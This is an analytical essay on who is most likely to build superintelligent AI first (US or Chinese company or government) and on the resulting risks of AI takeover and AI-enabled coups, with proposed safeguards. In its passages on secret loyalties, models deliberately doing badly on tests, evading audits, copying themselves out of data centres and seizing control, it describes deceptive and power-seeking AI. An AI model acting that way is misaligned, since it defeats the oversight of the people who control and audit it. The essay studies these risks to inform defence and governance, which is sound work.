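# Takeover risk by developer of superintelligent AI: company or government, United States or China

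## What is being compared, and who could build superintelligence first

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most such tasks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that systems smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and favour an internationally coordinated halt before anyone builds such systems.

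Analysts care who builds superintelligence first because the winner might be able to dominate everyone else. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how this could happen. A developer builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what human experts do). The AGI then does the research that improves AI, progress accelerates sharply in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence follows before rivals can respond. The developer could then automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop competitors from finishing their own systems. Superiority great enough to dominate all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought admits that its examples are speculative. If the acceleration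 is slow, stalls or depends on suppliers outside the project, rivals catch up and it matters much less who came first.

### AI takeover and human takeover

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In an AI takeover, misaligned systems gain control that no human can reverse. For example, a company might let its models run its research. The models pass every test while secretly steering their successors towards goals of their own. By the time anyone notices, the models control the weapons and data centres that people would need to stop them.

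In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to gain lasting, unaccountable control of a country or the world. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* gives the example of a chief executive who orders his AI workforce to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models pass it on until military AI systems also have it and stage a coup. Taking over a state this way is called an AI-enabled coup. A head of state would need less secrecy, since he could push openly for military AI that puts his orders above the law.

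A would-be dictator cannot use an AI that nobody can steer, so a human takeover requires someone to have solved, at least well enough, the same technical problem that leads to AI takeover if it goes unsolved. A developer can therefore be the safer choice on one of these dangers and the more dangerous choice on the other. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control to AI as "high" both for lightly regulated private development and for a national project run by the US government. They rate the risk of bad lock-in, which includes a stable global dictatorship, as "mid" for private development and "high" for the national project. These are the judgements of two people, and lock-in is a wider category than human takeover, but the ratings show a difference that a single measure of risk would hide.

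### Four developer types

The comparison covers four types of developer: an American company, the US government, a Chinese company and the Chinese party-state. They differ in who controls the leading project, which is not necessarily who owns it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides control into custody of the model, authority to release it, rules on who may use it, and the final say when these conflict. A company can keep its shareholders and still lose most of these powers.

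In the United States, the developer could change from a company to the government partway through the race. Forethought points out that a government starts with far more hard power than any company, can monitor what the company does, and can step in once the company is clearly becoming very powerful. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point by asking whether Washington would let private firms continue on their own if they were close to building the first nuclear bomb.

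The Cairo Review expects the US government to increase its control over AI companies gradually rather than seize them. Reporting duties and model tests come first, then government permission for some deployments and limits on who gets access, then classified development and priority use in a crisis. Nationalisation becomes a serious option only if those measures fall short or after a shock, partly because it would raise questions of compensation, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. Washington had already begun this process by mid-2026, with voluntary access to models before release and a temporary restriction on one of Anthropic's models. If an American company reaches superintelligence, the government may by then effectively control the project.

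A Chinese company, by contrast, already answers to the party. The Cairo Review lists the state's means of control: party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, compulsory registration of models, procurement, partnerships with state firms and the allocation of computing power. These leave Beijing little need to seize a company, and nationalising a lab could drive away its best researchers and slow its work. So the firm makes day-to-day technical decisions, but the state can overrule it on anything officials notice and care about.

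Moving a project from an American company to the US government could put different people in charge, under different law. Moving one from a Chinese company to the party-state changes less, because the party already had final authority over the company. The effect of government control therefore differs between the two countries, and one cannot estimate the risk from a Chinese government project by adding a "China effect" to a "government effect" worked out from the American case.

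Besides these four types, a coalition of democratic governments could build AGI. Forethought would prefer this to any single state building it, at least if one takes seriously the chance that the first project becomes a de facto world government.

### Three questions and a formula

Arguments about who should win the race often run together three questions:

- How likely is each developer to be first?
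- If a given developer is first, how likely is a takeover?
- If a takeover happens, how bad is it?

That American labs are ahead answers only the question of who will be first. *China won't win the AI race* keeps the questions apart: its author thinks China is behind and will probably stay there, and then asks whether a Chinese lead would really be worse. (The suggestion is that a party preoccupied with holding on to power has its own reasons to fear a rogue AI.)

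The likelihood of a takeover and its badness are harder to keep separate. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) was meant to discuss only badness. A reader on LessWrong objected that alignment may turn out to be hard. Davidson agreed that this would change the chance of an AI takeover, but asked whether it would change how bad the takeover would be. The reader thought it would affect both. That seems right, so likelihood and badness are distinct but not independent.

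For a given developer D, the expected loss if D is first is:

**p(AI takeover) × badness of AI takeover + (1 − p(AI takeover)) × p(human takeover) × badness of human takeover**

The probability of AI takeover is the chance that D's systems, or systems that spread from D's project, permanently escape human control. It depends on how hard alignment is and how careful D is.

The badness of an AI takeover is the value lost compared with a future without any takeover. Barnett and Scher expect that loss of control would probably end in human extinction. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats extinction as only one possible outcome, but says that survivors would still be disempowered and the long-run future would probably be much worse.

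The factor (1 − p(AI takeover)) is included because people can use AI to seize power only if AI has not already seized it. The probability of human takeover is therefore conditional on the systems staying under somebody's control. It is the probability that whoever controls them, or a small group around that person, uses them to rule unaccountably.

The formula measures the badness of human takeover and AI takeover on the same scale. The badness of human takeover plausibly depends on D, because D affects who would take over. Davidson argues, in what Forethought labels a rough research note, that human takeover could be worse than AI takeover, because future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would. The formula allows for this possibility, though many readers will find it hard to accept.

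The order of the terms matters because preventing AI takeover leaves open the possibility of human takeover. A and H denote how bad AI takeover and human takeover would be, and q is the probability of human takeover if AI takeover doesn't happen. If D's safety work lowers the probability of AI takeover by a small amount d, the expected loss falls by d × (A − qH). Safety work is therefore worth less if the developer would abuse an obedient system. If q is close to one and human takeover is worse than AI takeover, making the AI obedient makes the outcome worse.

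The formula simplifies in several ways. It treats the two takeovers as mutually exclusive and gives AI the first chance. But a human takeover might come first and end the race that creates much of the AI risk, or a misaligned AI might recruit ambitious humans by offering them power. The formula also leaves out war between great powers and misuse by terrorists, which Barnett and Scher count separately. And the condition "if D is first" does not specify how D came to be first. A developer that came from behind, perhaps through theft or by skipping tests, would pose a different risk from one that had led comfortably for years.

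The overall risk is the sum of each developer's expected loss multiplied by its chance of being first. The choice of whom to help win depends on how the developers compare and on any extra danger that helping creates by speeding up the race.

### Who leads in late 2026

American companies have led for years. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data, which run to December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States. American companies still led in late November 2026. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the composite index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 47.

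The size of the gap depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US models in general capabilities by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. A later Epoch AI estimate, based on data from January to May 2026, puts the gap at four months, or 8 index points, but it compares open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with US ones. The two comparisons nearly coincide for those months. The highest-scoring open-weight model in Epoch's table is Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at about 152 against 159 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, a closed Chinese model, scores slightly below Kimi. The gap may well have narrowed in early 2026, but the seven-month and four-month figures come from different measures and don't establish a trend.

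Other estimates are larger. Inc. Russia reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Ahmed thinks the lag may reach nine months as export controls on chips have more effect and American firms crack down on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. However, Ahmed's article presents a cyber-only figure from Epoch as if it covered AI in general. That figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores about as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months also covers only cyber tasks. Hacking skill matters for takeover, but the lag in cyber may differ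 from the lag in research or planning.

Gaps in test scores look much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a similar gap of 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, which Bloomberg Intelligence published on 5 October, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on that benchmark, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. But seven weeks later, Ahmed's figures from Artificial Analysis put the best Chinese model about 28% below the best American one.

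Most of that disagreement probably comes from the different measures used, since the models and dates differ only a little. A percentage gap depends on how hard the questions are. When the leading models can all answer most of them, a 3% difference may represent many months of progress. The gap in months is more useful for judging takeover risk, because a leader could use that time to take precautions or to extend its lead until rivals couldn't catch up. But it covers only released models. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, and a developer approaching superintelligence would have strong reasons to keep its best system in-house, so public rankings may be a poor guide to how advanced the best systems are.

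Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American frontier companies and a changing group of dozens of Chinese contenders. The size of the Chinese field makes it hard to guess which company there would be first. It also gives China some protection if any one lab fails, but does not by itself close the gap between the leading American and Chinese labs.

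In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a scholar at the research institute GovAI, doubts that China's other strengths could close its gap with the United States. China generates about twice as much electricity, but Qian argues that electricity cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that Chinese labs lack. Talent still flows mostly toward the United States, and of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's supposed advantage in data is also weak, because labs in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. *China won't win the AI race* puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Even the highest estimate it cites for Chinese government funding, $56 billion, leaves a wide gap.

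On this evidence, an American company is the most likely of the four to build superintelligence first. But the lead is only four to nine months, so a theft of model weights, a long pause in the United States or a change in chip supply could reverse it. It is much less certain that the company would still control its own project by then.

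## Arguments about who could seize power, a company leader or a head of state

A chief executive who tried to seize power with AI would start with the model and the people who know how to train it, while a head of state would start with armed forces, legal authority and a public that largely accepts his right to give orders. Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how each could do it. Davidson compares the two directly in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan.

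### Why rulers need other people

Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought argues that this need spreads power through a society, because any of these groups can refuse to cooperate.

Different types of coup need different amounts of cooperation. In a military coup, officers take over abruptly and illegally. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on his power one by one, for instance by packing the courts, until none are left. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

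A military coup can succeed with surprisingly few soldiers. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explained to AXRP that soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they side with whoever they expect other soldiers to side with. The plotters capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them and occupy important buildings. If nobody contradicts them, the announcement starts to look true. Soldiers who preferred the old government go along because they can't safely find out how many others feel the same way. Keeping power is harder. After one coup in Ghana, discontent spread so widely that the military handed power back to a more democratic government.

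In established democracies, soldiers expect each other to stay loyal to the constitution, so military coups are very rare. Soldiers can also stop a sitting leader from seizing power by refusing orders. Various commanders refused orders during South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, and this probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to Forethought's 2026 article *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

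Advanced AI could remove the need for all this cooperation. Robots could replace soldiers, and AI systems could replace the civil servants who might resign and the workers who might strike. After the coup, the new ruler could replace his own supporters too. Forethought is describing AI that beats top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, far more capable than anything available when the report came out. Davidson thinks it would be enough for 10% of military systems to obey the plotter during a constitutional crisis if the other 90% did nothing.

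The report identifies three things that would make such a coup more likely: AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

### Workforces loyal to one leader

Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to put one leader's orders above everything else by default, since lawmakers and the public will scrutinise any AI that goes into an army. But a head of state has a respectable reason to ask for this obedience, because he is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and today's military AI follows instructions and leaves questions of legality to its human operators. If robots that replace soldiers worked the same way, he would have an army that never refuses an illegal order. This could happen without anyone planning it. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots in a hurry and trains them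 to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first when the two conflict.

Davidson told AXRP that this route could work by itself. The leader wouldn't need exclusive access to a brilliant AI strategist, because getting all the robots to obey him is an obvious plan. He might also need little violence. He could have drones clear protesters from the streets and could fire or jail officials who refused to go along, and it would gradually become clear that nobody could stop him.

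A leader's opponents may not be able to do much, even with equally good AI. They could use it to analyse the danger and warn people, but they couldn't load their own software onto robots that the government owns. The people best placed to stop the leader are therefore the legislators, judges, procurement officials and engineers who, before the systems are deployed, have a say in how they take orders.

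A head of state could also gain a lot from civilian AI. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use in full. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce the law selectively against opponents and watch many more people. He could also use it to replace the staff of bodies that check him, such as an electoral commission. And if taxes on AI projects came to fund the state, he would have less reason to care whether citizens prosper, a familiar problem in countries that live off natural resources.

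A military commander has a weaker version of these advantages. He can give orders to the systems under his command and may influence how the military designs them. But he lacks the head of state's political standing, and other commanders have their own forces.

A chief executive can openly demand loyalty only inside his own company, but he could begin a takeover there. Forethought describes a company that replaces its senior engineers with AI trained to follow any legal instruction, after management has argued that further ethical limits would hurt productivity. Such a system would agree to build hidden loyalties into the next model, because no law forbids it. The chief executive would still lack an army, and to get control of one he would have to deceive the state, hack its weapons or build his own.

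### Secret loyalties

Deception is the route to power on which the company has the clearest advantage, because it trains the models. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarizes a paper by Kwon and colleagues, says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests and hasn't disclosed this. The loyalty may be narrow, with a set trigger producing a set action, or broad, with the model deciding when and how to help.

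The chief executive would use the method described earlier, in which each generation of models passes a secret loyalty on to the next. By the time the military tests the systems it is buying, the company's compromised models may already have worked hard to ensure that those systems pass. A head of state could also have someone insert a secret loyalty, but usually wouldn't need one.

Secrecy makes the company's route technically much harder. Davidson listed several obstacles for AXRP:

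- Somebody might keep a copy of the model and test it five years later with better methods.
- Records of the training data may survive, and employees may run tests that the plotter didn't foresee.
- The company's general-purpose model probably won't control weapons directly. It would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems and make sure that all of them remained controllable, while military contractors checked the designs.
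- Armed forces already look for foreign spies in their supply chains and could notice a domestic plot in the same way.

Davidson suspects that for most of an intelligence explosion, a plotter's AI would tell him, if he asked for advice, that he might get caught. A head of state who acts entirely in the open doesn't run that risk.

Filan objected that a company able to train a model to hide its goals should worry that the model is hiding goals from the company too, and that a chief executive with a comfortable life has little reason to risk starting an AI takeover by mistake. Davidson replied that if the company already considers its model safe enough to release, making it loyal to one person doesn't obviously make it less safe. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible before models can deceive their own developers, because training a model to pass particular tests is much easier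 than the model working out alone how to pass tests it has never seen. He conceded that a plotter would want to get his AI into the military faster than his competitors, and that fear of misalignment might hold him back. The objection is therefore somewhat reassuring if company leaders take misalignment seriously, but hardly reassuring otherwise.

In April 2025, Forethought thought that deception trained into existing models was basic and easy to discover. But *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a later paper by Kwon and colleagues, reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models and get them past black-box audits, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Auditors who can look inside the model may do better. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before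 answering some politically sensitive questions. This is far from helping him seize power, but Davidson thinks company leaders will be tempted to use their models to increase their own influence. He says Elon Musk already does this by altering the prompts of his chatbot, Grok, to promote political views he likes.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A company has exclusive access to its newest models by default. Forethought notes that companies use models internally for months before releasing them, and a few months could mean an enormous gap in capability once AI speeds up AI research. Access may also narrow within the company. The chief executive can demand an unrestricted, unmonitored version on the grounds that it makes him more productive, while AI replaces the researchers who would otherwise have seen what the model can do. If the model is secretly loyal to him, he can tell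 it to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

A head of state has to intervene to get the same position. He could demand access on national security grounds, or merge the leading companies into a centralised project that is the only one in the country training the most capable models. The US government has taken a small step in this direction. According to Forethought, a recent executive order gives at least some parts of the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. This access is not exclusive, because the company has the model too.

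Each actor would use such an advantage differently. A president could hack the military's robots, disable some and use the rest to impose martial law. Officers could hack an AI adviser that most of the armed forces rely on and have it tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support, which would serve the same purpose as seizing a radio station. A chief executive could design new weapons and build them in automated factories, with no workers who might warn the public.

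Davidson is less sure that exclusive access to superintelligent AI would be enough to seize power without loyal AI in the military. He told AXRP that the most obvious use of such access is to get advice on how to put loyal systems there. The idea that someone could build a private drone army from scratch depends on much stronger assumptions about what superintelligence could do.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in 2026, through a programme called Glasswing, started a debate about whether exclusive access had already begun. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that the model makes some kinds of coup more plausible, because fewer people would need to conspire to cause targeted disruption. *The coup that arrived early* objects that Glasswing is the exclusive access the coup report warned about, and that the danger doesn't depend on bad intentions.

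The objection seems overstated, because the report's strongest warning is against leaving dangerous capabilities with a single actor, and Glasswing involves several organisations. Forethought also recommends giving strong hacking capabilities first to those who secure critical systems. But a company chose who got access, and that choice matters more as models improve.

### Could a company become a world government?

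*AGI and World Government*, the Forethought note discussed earlier, compares three possible builders of the first AGI: a private company, a single government and a consortium of governments. It argues that the company is least likely to become a de facto world government, because the company's own government can overpower it and take it over. No higher authority can do the same to a government project, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts that chipmakers need. These threats would be weaker against a consortium, which would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain.

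This argument is about whether a company would keep its power, so it doesn't show that a human takeover is unlikely if a company develops superintelligent AI first. If the government takes over the company's project, the head of state gains control of the model and still commands the army. The probability of human takeover for a company project should therefore include cases where the government takes over the project and the head of state then uses it to seize power.

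The note still tentatively concludes that a government-led project would be better if the first project might end up ruling the world. A company's AGI would by default answer to the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. The chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders. Forethought also expects the government to intervene anyway, and would prefer a planned public project to one that officials set up in a rush without allies. On this view, the company is the worst qualified of the three to rule the world, although it is also the least likely to do so.

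All of this assumes that the government notices in time, and it may not. In April 2025, Forethought pointed out that no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. California and New York have since passed transparency laws, but Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* warns that disclosure is only as useful as the institutions that receive it. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, says that pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules leave the US government unable to compete with industry for AI experts. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that federal use of AI has accelerated but remains concentrated in a few large agencies. Giving the government access to models before release wouldn't help with a model that the company never releases.

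However, officials don't need to understand a model to arrest the person who controls it or cut the power to his data centres. A company also needs physical force to overthrow a state. Hacking the army's robots or planting secret loyalties in them works only once the army has many robots. Building a private force requires factories, which are hard to hide. In the coup report's example, a company raises trillions of dollars and builds a vast industrial base. The government sees that the company is powerful and tries to break it up as a monopoly, but it acts too late, and the chief executive has his robots make tiny drones to neutralise key officials.

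The claim about companies therefore seems right as long as armies consist mostly of humans and AI progress takes years. It is much weaker if progress takes months, or if one company's AI designs and runs most military systems. In that case, the government may have to rely on the company's own AI to find out whether the company is a threat.

### Safeguards for each kind of developer

Forethought recommends that companies adopt rules forbidding models from helping with coups, and technical measures that make the rules hard to evade. Auditors would have access to a model's internals, its training data and ideally the code that produced it, so that they could search for secret loyalties. Different teams would control different stages of training so that no executive could alter a model alone. The company would also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which would reveal later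 tampering. Davidson later suggested on the AXRP podcast that companies deposit copies of their models in a secure facility, so that a plotter couldn't destroy the evidence and investigators could examine it years later with better tools.

These measures do little against a head of state who openly orders the government's AI to obey him. For that case, the coup report proposes military systems that refuse illegal orders and a command structure in which no single person controls enough of them to stage a coup. In one version, orders pass through many human officers, who each control a small group of weapons. Another requires several people to approve any order to a large group of weapons. A more speculative option is to ban autonomous weapons from ever firing on their own country's citizens.

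Forethought's article from 2026 is about getting such limits into American law. Only a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military, even though such systems could eventually command whole battalions. Forethought suggests using the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year. Among its proposals are:

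- limits on how much autonomous force one person can command, and technical restrictions on where weapons can operate
- logs of government AI use that count as federal records, with automatic reports of suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees
- protection for national security whistleblowers who talk to Congress
- more auditors, and better AI for legislators and judges.

Companies can't do much of this monitoring themselves, because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. They also can't count on contract terms to restrain the government. A government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own, as the 2025 report argued, but it can punish the supplier. The Toda Peace Institute describes a company that kept explicit civilian safeguards and was excluded from federal contracts and labelled a national security risk.

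Some of the proposed safeguards would stop working if one project, or one branch of government, had much better AI than everyone else.

| Safeguard | Whose abuse it targets | Does it need comparable AI elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies' models check each other for secret loyalties | Company leader | Yes |
| The military buys AI from several independent projects | Company leader | Yes |
| One company's AI runs a weapon and another's can shut it down | Company leader | Yes |
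| Outside auditors inspect models and training records | Company leader | Mostly, since weaker AI may miss a well-hidden loyalty |
| Legislators and judges use AI to oversee the executive | Head of state | Yes |
| Several people must approve orders to large groups of weapons | Head of state or commander | No, if the approvers are independent |
| Humans hold a hard-coded off-switch for autonomous weapons | Any of them | No |
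| Whistleblowers have legal protection | Any of them | No, but humans must still work there |

Davidson says two companies are enough for many of the checks on company leaders. Even if one company's model is secretly loyal to its chief executive, the other company's model probably isn't loyal to that person. Having two companies doesn't protect against the president in the same way, because he could demand that both supply AI without safeguards. Giving other branches of government good AI matters more for that danger. Hadshar also favours this remedy in an interview with Qureshi.

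A centralised project removes the checks that depend on competition. Forethought points out that no outsider would understand secret loyalties as well as the project itself, and its own audits would rely on AI that might be compromised. With no competitors, the project would also have less reason to share its best models, and a single hidden flaw could affect every military system. However, centralisation might make AI takeover less likely by reducing competition and improving security.

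If a government centralises AI development in a single project anyway, Forethought wants courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries to oversee it, and several organisations to sell access to its models. In a 2026 article, Forethought also calls for outside audits and an expiry date. It recommends drafting the plan now because it thinks governments will probably create such a project in a crisis and use whatever template exists. Davidson thinks a carefully designed single project could carry less coup risk than today's arrangement, in which little constrains either company leaders or the executive, but he would still prefer several regulated projects.

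Anti-coup measures can become a way to gain power. A reader who replied to Forethought on LessWrong suggested, without really endorsing the idea, that a cynical leader could fight coups by installing his own allies to supervise the AI labs. It is also hard to decide what lawful AI should do when the law is unclear or bad. Filan noted that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and Davidson agreed that an army of strictly law-abiding machines might lock in too much. One option they discussed is to have the AI predict how the highest court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith, since judges can plot coups too.

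## Arguments about who would lose control of AI, a company or a government

Unlike a coup, an AI takeover can happen without any person seeking power. Losing control of their AI would be disastrous for both a chief executive and a president. Companies and governments differ in how rushed they are, how well they can protect the model, how much they understand about it, and whether anyone can make them stop.

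Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, covers many of these differences by considering what would happen if the US government merged the leading AI projects or shut down all but one. ("Western" mostly means American here, because Davidson and Hadshar assume that only the United States and China could build AGI soon.) Either step would leave one project instead of several and give the government much more control over it. These two changes don't have to go together, since a private company could have a monopoly and a government could own one of several competing projects.

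### Competition between companies

Companies want to release a model before their rivals do, and careful testing takes time. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A government that ran the only American project could choose a single set of danger signs that would require training to stop, and no domestic competitor could gain by ignoring them.

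Davidson and Hadshar think the safety benefit of having a single project is smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation can slow several companies at once. Competition can also improve safety. Companies may examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, or build safer models because customers prefer them.

It is doubtful that customers would leave a company because its models misbehave. A commenter on LessWrong noted that several companies had released models that blatantly lie, and that many people, including the commenter, used them anyway because they were more capable. A model that was secretly planning a takeover would probably behave well in everyday use, giving customers even less reason to leave. Davidson agreed that the comment counted somewhat against his argument, but didn't expect a typical government project to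 do much better. He had also become more worried about racing, and later thought that two projects were probably better than one, but that two were also better than six.

### The race with China

Centralising American AI development could make the race with China less intense by lengthening the American lead. A single project with all the chips that American companies now divide between them could reach human-level AI sooner. It could then slow down without losing its lead in the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first becomes able to escape control and safety research is most useful.

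Forethought lists several ways this could go wrong:

- China might centralise too, and might do it faster.
- Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project down.
- China could try to slow it down deliberately, for instance by blockading Taiwan.
- If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, it would find it politically hard to pause, even with a longer lead.

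Davidson and Hadshar guess that centralising US AGI development would make the race more intense. They think China would react more to the US government putting everything into AGI than to what the models can do. A commenter objected that a model of a given capability should be equally worth stealing whoever built it. One of the pair replied that a government project would also lead China to believe that AGI matters more than anything else and that the United States is out to dominate. The commenter found that plausible, but added that a project set up to make AI safe would give a different impression. This seems right, though most of the political pressure for a national project comes from people who want to beat China.

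China might also attack the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to respond with preventive sabotage if any state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. The threat of sabotage could slow AI development, which might help with alignment, but it could also lead to war. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as "high" for a US national project and "mid" for lightly regulated companies. They also warn that haste could cause a national project to lose control of its AI even if alignment turns out to be easy.

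A lot depends on whether China could keep up if it tried. Davidson and Hadshar concede that if China doesn't have enough chips, centralising could extend the American lead and reduce the risk of AI takeover. The chip shortage described earlier makes this a serious possibility.

### Theft and the spread of dangerous models

A thief who copies a model's weights shortens the leader's head start and may run the model with fewer precautions. Good security also makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out of the data centre. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a powerful enough model could do this even before its training is complete. She cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights.

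A single project has fewer systems to defend. One commenter on LessWrong illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose hackers have a 50% chance of breaking into a single project. If they had to divide their effort among three projects, their chance against each might fall to 33%, but they would still have a 70% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.67³). The chance of breaking into each would have to fall to about 21% for three projects to be as safe as one. This assumes that the break-ins are independent and that losing any of the three models would be as dangerous as losing the single project's model.

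However, a single project might attract larger and earlier attacks. It might also employ more people whom spies could recruit. Davidson and Hadshar compare three labs of 100 people each with a government project of 1,000. They think the important question is whether security is good enough, and one of them expects the US government could bring two to five projects up to level four, and perhaps level five, of a five-level security scale. They say they aren't security experts. If they are right, most of the improvement in security comes from government help, which doesn't require the government to own the project or shut down its competitors.

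Government control would probably protect dangerous models better from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the most resources and the strongest motive to steal them. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse by malicious actors as "low" for a national project and "high" for lightly regulated companies, partly because they expect some companies to publish the weights of very capable models. Limiting the spread of weights also reduces the risk of AI takeover, since anyone who has them can modify the model and remove its safeguards. But a government could ban the publication of dangerous models without taking over the companies that make them.

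### Money, time and competence

A government can pay for more computing power than any one company. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project gets far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. The argument for delaying later rather than now is that AI systems will eventually be able to do safety research themselves, so a month of delay after that point would produce much more safety work than a month now.

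A government project might instead be slow throughout. One commenter thought this was the most important point in the debate, and that Davidson and Hadshar had missed it by treating slowness only as a disadvantage in the race with China, when it is also a benefit if alignment is hard. Commenters then disagreed about why nuclear fusion had progressed slowly. One said that progress had slowed sharply after governments concentrated their money on a single large reactor design, while another blamed the lack of suitable magnets and electronics. One of the note's authors called the argument for slowness reasonable but didn't want bureaucracy that makes people less competent and slows everything, including safety research.

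The first government project would also have little experience. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that no national government is publicly known to run a frontier AGI project. Another commenter pointed to the thousands of small decisions that make an AI lab work, from hiring to fixing failed training runs, and expected a single project to make them less well than the best of several companies. However, a developer that builds AI quickly is not necessarily good at building it safely. A government would also probably employ many of the same engineers or hire their companies as contractors, so the biggest difference may be who gives the orders.

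Some people who take AI takeover seriously oppose a US project because they expect the government to handle the risk badly. One commenter predicted that President Trump would appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the danger. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It, argues that superintelligence would be catastrophic. It says that no government had a serious response to the problem as of August 2025, and that officials might never understand it. The US government has become more involved since then, but access to models doesn't guarantee that officials understand the risk. Davidson thinks a well-designed government project under responsible leaders could be far better than today's companies, but he doesn't expect to get one by default.

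### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A single project has no competitors to find flaws in its models, whether a company or a government owns it. A government can reduce scrutiny further by classifying the work. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project. Vice President Truman learned about it only after Roosevelt died. Similar secrecy around AI would help against spies, but it would also keep out independent researchers who might notice that a model was deceiving its testers.

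Companies also keep secrets, but an employee worried about a company's model can move to a competitor. If there is only one project, its employees have nowhere else to do the same work. Whistleblower law may not help much. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that US law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about whether it exists. She would extend the protection to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

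### Fewer projects and the power to stop rivals

The objection that Davidson and Hadshar discussed at greatest length compares each attempt to build AGI to a draw from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems, so more projects mean more draws. The commenter who made this argument used a 5% risk per draw as an example. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one project builds a misaligned system is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six.

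The argument also depends on aligned systems being unable to protect people from a misaligned one. The commenter believes attack is easier than defence, because humans die easily and a hostile AI could blackmail a few of them into helping it. On this view, an aligned system built three months earlier wouldn't make much difference.

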